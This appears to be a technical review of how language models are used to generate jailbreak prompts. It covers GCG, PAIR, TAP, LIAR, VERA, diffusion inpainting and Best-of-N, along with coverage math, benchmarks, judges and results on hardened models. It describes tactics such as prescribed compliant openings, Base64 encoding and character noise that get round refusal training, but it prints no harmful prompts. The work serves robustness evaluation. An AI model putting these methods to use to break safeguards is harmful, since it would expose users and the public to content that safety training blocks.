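# Language models as generators of adversarial prompts: search cost, naturalness and transfer between models

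## Background: jailbreaks and the search for them

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give a harmful answer that its safety training should have prevented. Evaluators look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix the failures, and because the effort needed to find one is a rough measure of a model's robustness. People found the early examples by trying prompts by hand, and shared what worked on social media. Researchers have since automated more of the search with algorithms and, more recently, with other language models.

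### Where refusals come from, and why rewording gets round them

A chat model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, some of it objectionable. The developer then fine-tunes it on preferences. Human raters or another model compare candidate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Where the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse such requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call the result a refusal mechanism. This fine-tuning changes the probabilities of answers but mostly leaves in place what the model learned in pretraining, so a prompt that makes a refusal improbable may still produce the harmful answer.

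In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why such prompts exist even after extensive safety training. They called the first competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for being safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. In one of their attacks, the prompt told the model to begin its answer with a certain harmless-looking phrase. Models learn to obey harmless instructions, and a refusal would rarely follow that phrase in ordinary text. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is fairly direct evidence for their explanation, since only the prescribed opening changed.

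The other reason Wei and colleagues gave was mismatched generalisation, meaning that pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, large models learn to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but safety examples probably contain none of it, so a model may answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English. The evidence for this reason is more circumstantial, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes of these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques a model can withstand one at a time, provide evidence for mismatched generalisation.

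Simple rewording can make a failed jailbreak work. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated attack that failed on some requests to GPT-3.5. One of the researchers then spent up to thirty seconds on each failed request, rephrasing the readable part of the prompt in ordinary words, and nearly all of them worked.

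### The terms, on a harmless example

Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends, and an evaluator wants to test how well the training works. The chatbot is the *target model*. The evaluator picks ten novels, and revealing the ending of each one counts as one *behaviour*. A second language model, the *generator*, writes five differently worded prompts for each novel, so the *budget* is five attempts per behaviour. A third model, the *judge*, checks whether each answer reveals the ending. For four of the ten novels, at least one of the five attempts succeeds. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of behaviours with at least one success, so here it is 40%.

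Suppose those four novels account for six successful prompts in total. Then 6 of the 50 prompts worked, or 12%. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR this way, as the percentage of test cases that succeed. Lüdke and colleagues, in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), count a behaviour as broken if any sampled answer is harmful, which gives a per-behaviour share like the 40% figure. In this report, ASR means the per-behaviour share unless stated otherwise.

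The ASR can only go up as the budget grows, so an ASR reported without its budget is not very informative. It also doesn't show how hard each behaviour was to elicit. The underlying quantity is *coverage*, written α, which is the probability that one prompt drawn from the generator succeeds on the target for a given behaviour. A behaviour with three successes in five attempts counts the same towards the ASR as a behaviour with one success in five, though the estimates of α are 0.6 and 0.2.

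Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the whole task in one line. Given a harmful goal G,

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where P may be any sequence of tokens whatever. Nothing in the definition requires P to be readable, and a good deal of what follows turns on that.

What an attacker can do also depends on access. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the probability of a particular output. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Some interfaces fall in between because they also return token probabilities. Outsiders have only black-box access to most proprietary models, and the deployed product may also screen prompts and answers with separate detectors that the attacker cannot compute gradients through.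 An attacker can still run a white-box search on an open model and try the result on a closed one. Papers do not use these terms quite uniformly. Lüdke and colleagues list some methods as white-box because they optimise against each target, even where the method needs only the target's replies.

### Test cases from language models, then gradient search

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, showed that a language model could write test questions in place of a human evaluator. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to generate half a million questions from a one-line prompt, put the questions to a chatbot version of the same model, and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions (18,444) drew one. Reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, raised the rate above 40%, but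 the questions became repetitive, with 78% of them containing the word "invisible".

These were not quite jailbreaks, because a hand-written prompt had made the target into a chatbot and it had no safety training to bypass. But Perez and colleagues required test cases to be in well-formed natural language, a requirement that later work often dropped. They wanted the failures to resemble ones that users might run into, and they contrasted such test cases with the nonsense strings that gradient-based search tends to produce.

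The next influential method was gradient-based search. Zou and colleagues leave the harmful request as it is and append a suffix, a short run of tokens which the algorithm may change. They aim to make the target begin its answer with an affirmative restatement of the request, on the reasoning that a model which has begun to comply will usually carry on. (Wei and colleagues exploited the same tendency by hand.) If x is the full input and y* the desired opening, the loss to minimise is

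L(x) = −log p(y* | x).

The algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), first uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the suffix. It then draws a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the true loss, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

GCG is slow because tokens are discrete. An attacker on an image classifier can shift every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient gives, but a token can only be swapped for another. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap, so the algorithm has to check candidates by running the model. There are also about 10^90 possible suffixes of twenty tokens with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, and GCG changes one token per step. With the default settings, it evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 per behaviour, which Chao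 and colleagues estimate takes about 17 million tokens. Zou and colleagues could spread this computation over 25 behaviours by optimising one suffix for all of them at once. Their best such suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84% of new behaviours by their own count.

The text is unreadable because the loss has no term for readability. The algorithm accepts whichever token makes the affirmative opening more probable, whether or not it makes sense beside its neighbours. Only a minute fraction of the possible strings read as English, so a search that doesn't favour English is unlikely to produce it.

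### Generators that write readable prompts

Candidate prompts written by a language model are readable with little or no extra effort. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a 2023 method from several of the researchers who later built JailbreakBench, an attacker model proposes a prompt, receives the target's reply and revises the prompt. Against Vicuna, an open chat model with light safety training, Chao and colleagues measured an ASR of 69% for PAIR after an average of 34 queries per behaviour, and 80% for GCG after 256,000. Counting queries somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage, because a GCG query is a single evaluation of the loss while a PAIR query produces a whole answer, but GCG still uses around 1,400 times as many tokens. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that PAIR takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents per jailbreak on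 an ordinary processor. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text (text that is hard for a language model to predict) cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna to 3% and left PAIR's unchanged.

PAIR needed few queries, but it elicited none of the 100 behaviours from Llama 2, which had heavier safety training. GCG elicited 3% of them.

Later generators try to avoid a new search for each behaviour. Lüdke and colleagues use a pretrained diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text from the context on both sides. They fix the harmful answer and let the model fill in a prompt that could have led to it, without training the model to attack. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) starts from a similar model and trains it further, using data on which of its own prompts drew more harmful answers from a target model. The evaluator does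 this training once, so the compute it takes is spread over many later uses.

Any such generator should beat Best-of-N, a much cruder method that uses no model to write its prompts. Best-of-N makes random character-level changes to the plain request and tries many versions. It does no optimisation, and producing the variants takes almost no compute. Lüdke and colleagues found that it reached a 100% success rate on Phi 4 Mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, three open models with ordinary safety training. The comparison needs harder targets, because a generator that also scores 100% on these models can't be shown to be better than Best-of-N.

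### Benchmarks, judges and hardened targets

Before 2024, results were nearly impossible to compare across papers because each group chose its own requests and test of success. JailbreakBench provides 100 behaviours in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic to catch models that refuse everything. HarmBench is larger, with 510 behaviours (400 of them text only), and Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence was consistently effective, and larger models were not more robust. They also found that changing the maximum length of the target's answer can change the ASR by up to 30%. They set this limit at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench uses 150 by default, so results from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

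The judge matters at least as much. Zou and colleagues reported 56% for GCG on Llama 2 with a separate suffix for each behaviour, against the 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues put GCG's lower numbers down mainly to harder behaviours and a more conservative judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a similar experience with a claim that merely translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge, StrongREJECT, therefore gives no credit for the mere absence of a refusal:

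score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings on a five-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to reproduce these scores with less compute. To compute an ASR from the scores, a researcher has to choose a threshold. An answer with 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness scores 0.625, which counts as a success in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, where the threshold is 0.5, but as a failure in *All you need to break LLMs*, where it is 0.8. Judges also make mistakes, and they more often count a failed attack as a success than the reverse.

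As difficult targets, researchers mostly use open models that have been further trained to resist attacks. Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert the internal states that lead to harmful output, so that the answer breaks down before it becomes useful. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden activations during training and teaches it to behave safely despite this. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) instead perturbs the numerical vectors that represent input tokens, which takes far less computation than searching for real attack prompts. MixAT combines such input perturbations with actual attack text.

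The hardening makes the older attacks much less effective. In the experiments of Lüdke and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 70% of behaviours on Llama 3 8B, 20% on its LAT version, 8% with Circuit Breakers and 1% with MixAT. Best-of-N's success rate fell from 100% to 6% with LAT and 2% with MixAT, but was still 77% with Circuit Breakers, so a model that withstands gradient search may still be vulnerable to random typing errors.

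There are three questions to ask about generators. How much work does it take to find a successful prompt, counting failed attempts and any training? Are the prompts natural enough that a person might have written them, or only predictable enough to pass a filter? Do they transfer to models they were not made for?

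## Theory: prompt search as sampling

JailbreakBench's one-line statement of the task treats a prompt as either working or failing. Most target models choose their words partly at random, though, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Lüdke and colleagues therefore rate a prompt by its average result. Write P_f(y | x) for the probability that the target model f answers prompt x with response y, and let a judge give each response a harm score between 0 and 1. The expected harm of a prompt is then

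r_f(x) = the average harm score over responses y from P_f(· | x),

and the attacker's problem is to find the x that makes r_f(x) as large as possible.

An evaluator usually needs only a prompt that is harmful enough, not the most harmful one. The evaluator can therefore draw prompts from a distribution in which successful ones are reasonably common and try them on the target, rather than treat the search as an optimisation problem, as GCG does.

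### The coverage formula

Choose a threshold τ, say 0.5, and let A be the set of prompts whose expected harm on the target is at least τ. For a given behaviour, the generator supplies the proposal distribution, meaning the distribution of candidate prompts before anyone tries them on the target. The coverage α is the probability that this distribution gives to A. A single draw misses A with probability 1 − α. If the draws are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − α)^N, so

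Pr(at least one success in N draws) = 1 − (1 − α)^N.

If a generator's coverage α, the probability it assigns to prompts that work, is 0.02, then a hundred draws include at least one working prompt with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Reaching 95% takes 149 draws, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3. When α is small, the number needed for 95% is about 3/α, so a generator with a tenth of the coverage needs about ten times as many draws. For a given target, the number of draws depends only on α, and vocabulary size and prompt length don't appear in the formula.

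The formula doesn't describe PAIR, because PAIR's successive revisions are not independent draws. This definition of α also differs slightly from what experiments count. A prompt that gets a fully harmful answer one time in ten has an expected harm of 0.1 and lies outside A, yet experiments count those answers as successes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by treating each attempt as a fresh pass through the generator, the target and the judge. The formula is exact if α is the probability that such a pass succeeds, and this reading is more useful for experiments.

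Whether an evaluator uses a fixed number of queries on new prompts or on repeated replies to the same prompt can change the chance of success. Suppose that one prompt in ten works every time and the others never work. Ten different prompts produce at least one success 65% of the time, while ten replies to a single prompt do so only 10% of the time. If every prompt instead works on one attempt in ten, both methods succeed 65% of the time. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) therefore uses separate budgets, N for prompts and M for replies to each prompt. Under these assumptions, new prompts are never worse per query. Biroli nevertheless finds that sampling more than one reply per prompt can save compute, which is possible only if a new prompt takes more compute than another reply.

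### Why an average α misleads

The formula applies to one behaviour. A benchmark has a hundred or more, some much harder than others, and putting their average α into the formula can overstate the ASR. Suppose that half the behaviours have α = 0.1 and the other half have α = 0. The average is 0.05, so the formula predicts an ASR of 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, at 50 draws. By then the attack will have succeeded on nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the true ASR is about 50%, and a larger budget won't raise it further.

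| Draws per behaviour | ASR predicted from the average α | True ASR | α inferred from the true ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 0.045 |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 0.014 |
| 500 | 100% | 50% | 0.0014 |

The pooled prediction can only be too high, because the failure probability (1 − α)^N is convex in α, so its average over the behaviours is at least as large as its value at the average α. The last column gives the α inferred by solving the formula from the measured ASR. This inferred α depends on the budget, and at 50 draws it equals neither half's α nor the average. Lüdke and colleagues write that ASR as a function of N directly estimates α. That is right for repeated trials of one behaviour, but the ASR they report averages over 100 behaviours, each with its own α. An inferred α that keeps falling as N grows is a sign that the behaviours differ.

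Real benchmarks show this pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts, among other tasks. For each individual prompt, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. The average over prompts falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because the hardest prompts make up more and more of the remaining failures. (The paper plots minus the logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare.) The exception, Llama 3 8B, supports this explanation because it has no long tail of very hard prompts and its average doesn't follow a power law.

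Feng and colleagues turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that α varies across behaviours according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Averaging the failure probability over this distribution gives, for large N,

ASR at N draws ≈ 1 − C × N^(−a),

where the constant C depends on a and b. The exponent a is small when many behaviours have an α close to zero. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that they use in a simulation, the average α is 0.09, and the pooled formula would predict practically certain success at 100 draws. The Beta model gives about 74% at 100 draws and 89% at 1,000. To forecast a real attack, they fit a and b to the number of successes in 100 attempts per behaviour and scale up the ASR already measured. Their forecasts of ASR at 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average,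 against 12.04 for a naive baseline.

Differences between behaviours can also reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of attempts grows. The generator above, with α = 0.1 on half the behaviours, has a success rate of 5% after one attempt and 50% after 50. A generator with α = 0.03 on all behaviours starts lower, at 3%, but reaches 78% after 50 attempts. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, where Best-of-N started behind the ADV-LLM attack but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

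Biroli disputes the pure power law and proposes a model in which the logarithm of α is roughly normally distributed across behaviours, which leaves fewer extremely hard ones than a Beta distribution does. The exponent then rises with N, so a power law fitted at small budgets will understate the ASR at very large ones. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 draws and extrapolated successfully to 10,000. But most of these experiments added random noise to the target's numerical input, and the rest used character-level changes. The mathematics should carry over to prompts from a fixed generator, but Biroli did not test any.

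Both models have a limitation that matters more for heavily defended targets. Neither allows an α of exactly zero, so both imply that every behaviour gives way eventually. Experiments can't settle this, because a finite number of failures never shows that α is zero. If 2,000 independent draws all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that α is below about 0.0015. (A judge that makes occasional mistakes adds a further problem at large N, since it will sooner or later report a success even where α is zero.)

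### From a harmful answer back to a prompt

A generator is useful to the extent that it makes α large, and one way to do this is to start from the answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it readily supplies the probability of a response given a prompt. An attacker wants the reverse, a prompt given a harmful response y*. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y*) = p(x, y*) / p(y*) = p(x) × p(y* | x) / p(y*).

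A left-to-right model can compute p(x) × p(y* | x) for any one prompt x and target response y*, but to sample from p(x | y*) exactly it would have to compute this product for every possible prompt. A model of the joint distribution p(x, y), which covers prompts and responses together, can generate a prompt from a response as well as a response from a prompt. A diffusion language model approximates such a model. Lüdke and colleagues begin with the whole sequence masked and let the model predict all of it. They then write y* over the response part, keep some of the predicted prompt, and let the model predict the rest again. Enough rounds of this produce a complete prompt that is approximately a sample from p(x | y*).

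The bookshop example shows that such a model draws prompts in proportion to how often they occur together with the answer, rather than how well they work. Suppose that in a large collection of text about novels, 8% of passages open with a direct question about how the book ends, and 5% of these reveal the ending, since most people decline to spoil it. Another 1% open with a request for a study guide, and 60% of those reveal the ending. If no other opening leads there, the joint probabilities are 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Conditional on the ending appearing, the model will therefore write a direct question 40% of the time and a study-guide request 60% of the time. The direct question gets that many draws because it is so common, even though it works only one twelfth as often as the study-guide request. This preference for common prompts ought to make the samples read more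 like ordinary text, but it may also waste many of them on requests that a safety-trained model has learned to refuse.

### A lower bound on coverage

Lüdke and colleagues give a reason to expect that α will not be negligible. All large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they should roughly agree about which prompts lead to which responses. To make this precise, they introduce a reference distribution q(x, y), which one can think of as the distribution of the training text, and measure how far the generator and the target lie from it. Their measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They make two assumptions:

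- The generator's distribution over prompts, p(x | y*), is within ε₁ of q(x | y*).
- The target's distribution over responses, P_f(y | x), is within ε₂ of q(y | x) for every prompt x.

Let r_q(x) be the expected harm of a prompt when the response comes from q instead of the target. The proof has four steps.

1. Harm scores lie between 0 and 1, so moving from q to a distribution within ε₂ of it can change an average score by at most ε₂. Hence r_f(x) ≥ r_q(x) − ε₂ for every prompt.
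2. Let B be the set of prompts with r_q(x) ≥ τ + ε₂. For any prompt in B, step 1 gives r_f(x) ≥ τ, which is the condition for belonging to A, the set of prompts that succeed on the target. So B lies inside A.
3. A set is at least as probable as any set inside it. The coverage α, which is the generator's probability of A, is therefore at least its probability of B.
4. The generator's probability of B differs from q(B | y*) by at most ε₁.

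Together these give

α ≥ q(B | y*) − ε₁,

and putting the right-hand side into the coverage formula gives a lower bound on the probability of success in N draws, as long as q(B | y*) is at least ε₁.

Suppose that 3% of the prompts that precede y* under the reference belong to B. If ε₁ = 0.01, then α is at least 0.02, and at least one of a hundred draws succeeds with probability 87% or more, as in the earlier calculation. If ε₁ = 0.03, the bound is only α ≥ 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any success, though the generator might still be excellent.

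This makes the size of ε₁ important, but Lüdke and colleagues don't measure it. They point out that training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how two distributions differ, between the data distribution and the model. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2). To guarantee ε₁ = 0.01 from this bound, the divergence over an entire prompt would have to be below 0.0002, and small errors at each token add up over a prompt. Training also reduces the divergence averaged over all text. Any particular harmful response is extremely rare, so a model could be very accurate on average but inaccurate about what comes before that response. The theorem is correct, but it seems unlikely that anyone could show ε₁ is small enough for it to give a useful number.

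### Whether the assumptions survive safety training

The assumption about the target has a more basic problem, because safety training is meant to move a model away from its training text on harmful prompts. Suppose a plainly worded harmful request has an expected harm of 0.9 under the data distribution and 0.05 on a target that nearly always refuses it. By step 1 of the proof, ε₂ must then be at least 0.85. With τ = 0.5, a prompt belongs to B only if its expected harm under q is at least 1.35. No score exceeds 1, so B is empty and the bound is zero. The same happens for almost any model that refuses plain harmful requests, which includes almost every target worth testing.

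Lüdke and colleagues reply that the proof uses closeness only on high-reward prompts, so the target can differ from the reference q elsewhere. They add that q can be any distribution that both models are close to on those prompts, and need not be the distribution of the training text. It can even be the safety-trained target itself, in which case ε₂ is zero.

Limiting the requirement to high-reward prompts doesn't make the bound hold if q is still the training text, because the plainly worded request is a high-reward prompt under that distribution and the target no longer answers it as the training text does. The proof does work for a narrower set G, containing the prompts that score at least τ + ε₂ under the training text and on which the target's answers have stayed within ε₂ of it. Every prompt in G still succeeds on the target, so the rest of the proof goes through and α ≥ q(G | y*) −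 ε₁. This bound is somewhat informative, since G consists of harmful prompts that safety training failed to reach, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation. But nobody can tell how large G is without trying prompts on the target, which is also how one would measure α.

Taking the target as its own reference eliminates ε₂ but has more serious drawbacks. ε₁ becomes the distance between the generator and the prompts that would precede y* under the safety-trained target, and the reasons for expecting ε₁ to be small all concerned shared training text. Lüdke and colleagues accept that the analysis then reduces to the overlap α, which measures whether the generator covers the prompts that still work. The explanation of why one set of prompts should work on many targets is also weaker, because it depended on all the targets lying close to a single reference, and now each target has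 its own.

The theory often seems to rename coverage rather than predict it. Lüdke and colleagues cite the high ASR on hardened models as direct evidence that the overlap persists, but they also use the overlap to explain the high ASR. Two of their four predictions could hardly fail, because ASR rises with the budget and levels off for independent draws from any generator, and safety training that removes successful prompts lowers α by definition.

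Their other predictions could more easily have turned out false. If shared text is what matters, generators trained on more of it should do better, and prompts written without access to any target should work on several. They report evidence for both, but the weakest of the three diffusion models they compared also began its training as a left-to-right model, so the models differed in more than the amount of training text. A stronger test would be to forecast α for each behaviour on a new target before sending it any prompts, but their theory does not yet provide a way to do this. For now, it is better to treat α as something to measure, and the fidelity argument as a plausible reason why it might be large.

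### VERA: training the generator towards the posterior

If a generator's coverage is too low, the evaluator can try to raise it by training. Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, start from the same conditional distribution, but define it with the target model's own probabilities, and they let y* stand for any satisfactory harmful answer instead of one fixed text. They can't sample from this distribution directly, so they train a small language model to approximate it. If g(x) is the probability that this model writes prompt x, the aim is to minimise the KL divergence from g(x) to P(x | y*). Bayes' rule splits log P(x | y*) into log P(y* | x) + log P(x) − log P(y*), and the last of these doesn't depend on g. Minimising the divergence therefore amounts to maximising the average, over prompts that the generator writes, of

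log P(y* | x) + log P(x) − log g(x).

Here log P(y* | x) rewards success on the target. The prior P(x) is the same language model before training, so log P(x) rewards plausible text. The term −log g(x) rewards spread, because it is large when the generator gives no single prompt much probability. If two prompts are equally plausible and work equally well, putting half the probability on each instead of all of it on one raises the objective by log 2, or about 0.69, and leaves the other terms unchanged.

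With only black-box access, the attacker can't compute P(y* | x), so Lochab and colleagues use the judge's score for a single reply instead. In each round, the generator writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them and the judge scores the answers. Each prompt's total is a reward, the log of the judge's score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. A standard reinforcement learning update (REINFORCE) then makes prompts with high totals more probable. Developers use much the same method to train models to be safe. The penalty's weight is adjustable, and in one of Lochab and colleagues' comparisons, removing the penalty cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 94% to 77%.

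The prompts from a trained generator do not necessarily follow the distribution in the theory. The reward for spread is fairly weak, because a generator that found only one of ten equally good families of prompts would lose just log 10, or about 2.3. Noise in the judge's scores could easily hide that loss. Lochab and colleagues also stop training as soon as one prompt succeeds, because the generator degenerated if they continued, so training usually ends well short of the optimum.

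Training also depends on the initial coverage. If α is 0.001, a batch of thirty prompts contains a success only about 3% of the time. Partial scores from the judge can guide training before the first success, but as Lochab and colleagues acknowledge, when the target refuses everything, the scores are uniformly low and the generator has almost nothing to learn from. The method is therefore least reliable on robust targets, where a better generator would be most useful.

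### LIAR: how close is the best of N to the best possible?

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, begin with an objective of the same form, a reward for harm minus a weighted penalty for departing from a reference generator ρ₀. This objective has an exact solution,

ρ*(x) ∝ ρ₀(x) × exp(reward(x) / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. With the log of the judge's score as the reward, this is also the distribution that VERA's training aims for. Sampling from it is intractable in general, so their method, LIAR, does no training. It draws N candidate suffixes from ρ₀, adds each to the harmful request, and keeps the one with the highest reward.

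Their theorem compares this procedure with an optimal attacker, one whose prompts have the highest expected reward. It states that

gap ≤ KL(optimal attacker, ρ₀) / (N − 1),

so the gap shrinks towards zero as N grows. This sounds like a guarantee that enough samples will produce a jailbreak almost as harmful as the best one possible. But the gap in the theorem is not the difference in expected harm that the paper defines at first. In the proof, Beetham and colleagues replace each prompt's reward by the logarithm of its rank, where the rank is the share of the generator's own prompts that score lower. A prompt that beats 99% of them has a rank of 0.99 and a log-rank of about −0.01, whether its answer is seriously harmful or merely a slightly less firm refusal than the others.

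Ignoring ties, the rank of a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every target, so the best of N draws has an average log-rank of exactly −1/N. No attacker can have a log-rank above zero, so the gap to the optimal attacker is at most 1/N. This bound holds whether the target is undefended or refuses everything, and it requires no knowledge of the optimal attacker. The theorem therefore describes how thoroughly N draws search the generator's distribution, but not whether that distribution contains anything harmful. Beetham and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not extend to practical settings.

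To estimate the chance of harm from the best prompt's rank, the evaluator also needs α, the fraction of the generator's prompts that succeed. If α is 0.001, the best of 100 draws will outrank about 99% of the generator's prompts on average, but the probability that any of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

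## Experiments with generators not trained to attack

The simplest way to estimate coverage is to measure how often prompts work when they are written by a language model that was not trained to attack. Such generators differ mainly in what they start from. In the bookshop example, one generator might ask how the novel ends, read the chatbot's refusal and try a new approach. Another might keep the question and write a hundred continuations of it. A third could start from a sentence that gives away the ending and write a question that might have come before it. Researchers have tried all three approaches on harmful behaviours.

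### Revising prompts from feedback: PAIR and TAP

In PAIR, the generator is an ordinary chat model that follows written instructions. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tell it which behaviour to elicit, suggest a style of persuasion and give examples of how to improve a weak prompt. After each failed attempt, the generator receives the target's answer and the judge's verdict, then writes a revised prompt and an assessment of whether it improves on the last one. The generator has the full history of these exchanges, but the target receives each prompt without it.

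By default, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, with up to three prompts in each, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts per behaviour. At least a third of these are first attempts, which the generator writes before it has any feedback. With these settings, PAIR is closer to independent sampling than the "refinement" in its name suggests.

With the open model Mixtral as the generator, PAIR elicited 88% of the JailbreakBench behaviours from Vicuna and 4% from Llama 2. JailbreakBench reports 69% and 0% for the same two models, so PAIR's results evidently depend on details of the set-up.

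The choice of judge matters. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 pairs of prompts and answers. They chose Llama Guard because they cared most about avoiding false positives. It wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless cases and missed 47% of the jailbreaks. This priority makes sense for PAIR because a false positive ends the search and counts as a success, whereas after a missed jailbreak PAIR only has to send more prompts.

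Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, turns the same loop into a tree search. The generator writes several revisions of each prompt, and a second model discards any that stray from the original request. The target answers the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

In both methods, a person has to write instructions suggesting how to attack, and the generator's weights never change. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* treats both as weaknesses, because the instructions bias the generator towards the strategies their writer thought of, and fixed weights limit how far it can adapt to a particular target.

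### Continuing the request: LIAR

LIAR uses neither feedback nor instructions. Beetham and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, old model, to write short continuations of 104 harmful requests from AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over six target models, was 33% after one attempt, 60% after ten and 79% after a hundred.

The average α is misleading here. If every request had an α of 0.33 on every target, ten attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The measured rate was 60%, which means that attempts succeed almost at once for some combinations of request and target and rarely or never for others. About a fifth of the combinations still had no success after a hundred attempts. The average also combines targets as different as Vicuna and Llama 2, so it is a poor guide to either.

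LIAR's main advantage is speed. Beetham and colleagues report that GPT-2 writes all 10,400 continuations in about 14 minutes, while GCG takes around 26 hours to find one suffix for each of the 104 requests. Neither figure includes the time the target needs to answer the prompts, and LIAR produces a hundred times as many. GCG's single suffix per request worked 86% of the time, so LIAR came fairly close with much less computation. AdvPrompter, which first spends about 22 hours training its generator, reached 87% with a hundred attempts.

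Every LIAR prompt contains the original request word for word. Beetham and colleagues left PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N out of their comparison because those methods alter the request and may change its meaning. The same concern applies to a generator that is given only an answer and not the request.

### Working back from an answer

One way to sample a prompt given a response is to train a model that writes from right to left. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*. If the prompt x consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, such a model computes

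p(x | y*) = p(xₙ | y*) × p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ, y*) × … × p(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ, y*).

The model starts from the harmful answer y* and writes the prompt backwards in a single pass, using ordinary predictions of one token at a time. It learns from ordinary text in reverse order and needs no examples of attacks. According to *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, the method's prompts transferred better and had lower perplexity than those from gradient search.

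The drawback is that somebody has to train the reverse model, since developers rarely release one. Developers have already released general-purpose diffusion language models, which an attacker can use unchanged. However, a diffusion model's samples are only approximate, whereas a reverse model samples exactly from the distribution it has learned. Lüdke and colleagues call their version of the attack inpainting, after the filling in of missing parts of an image.

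### The diffusion experiment

Lüdke and colleagues used the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. The benchmark supplies an opening for a compliant answer to each one, a short sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. They fixed this opening as the response and had the diffusion model fill in 2,000 prompts for each behaviour. They generated these prompts without any access to the targets and then sent the same set to all six of them. The judge was StrongREJECT, with a threshold of 0.5. (Human labels and stricter thresholds both lower such figures.)

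The ASR was 100% on the three ordinary models, Phi 4 Mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Since Best-of-N did equally well there, the informative results are those on the hardened versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Budget per behaviour | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 2,000 prompts | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3 | 2,000 prompts | 59% | 41% | 20% |
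| Paraphrases by the ordinary Llama 3 | 2,000 prompts | 34% | 28% | 12% |
| Best-of-N | 2,000 prompts | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| GCG | 500 optimisation steps | 20% | 8% | 1% |

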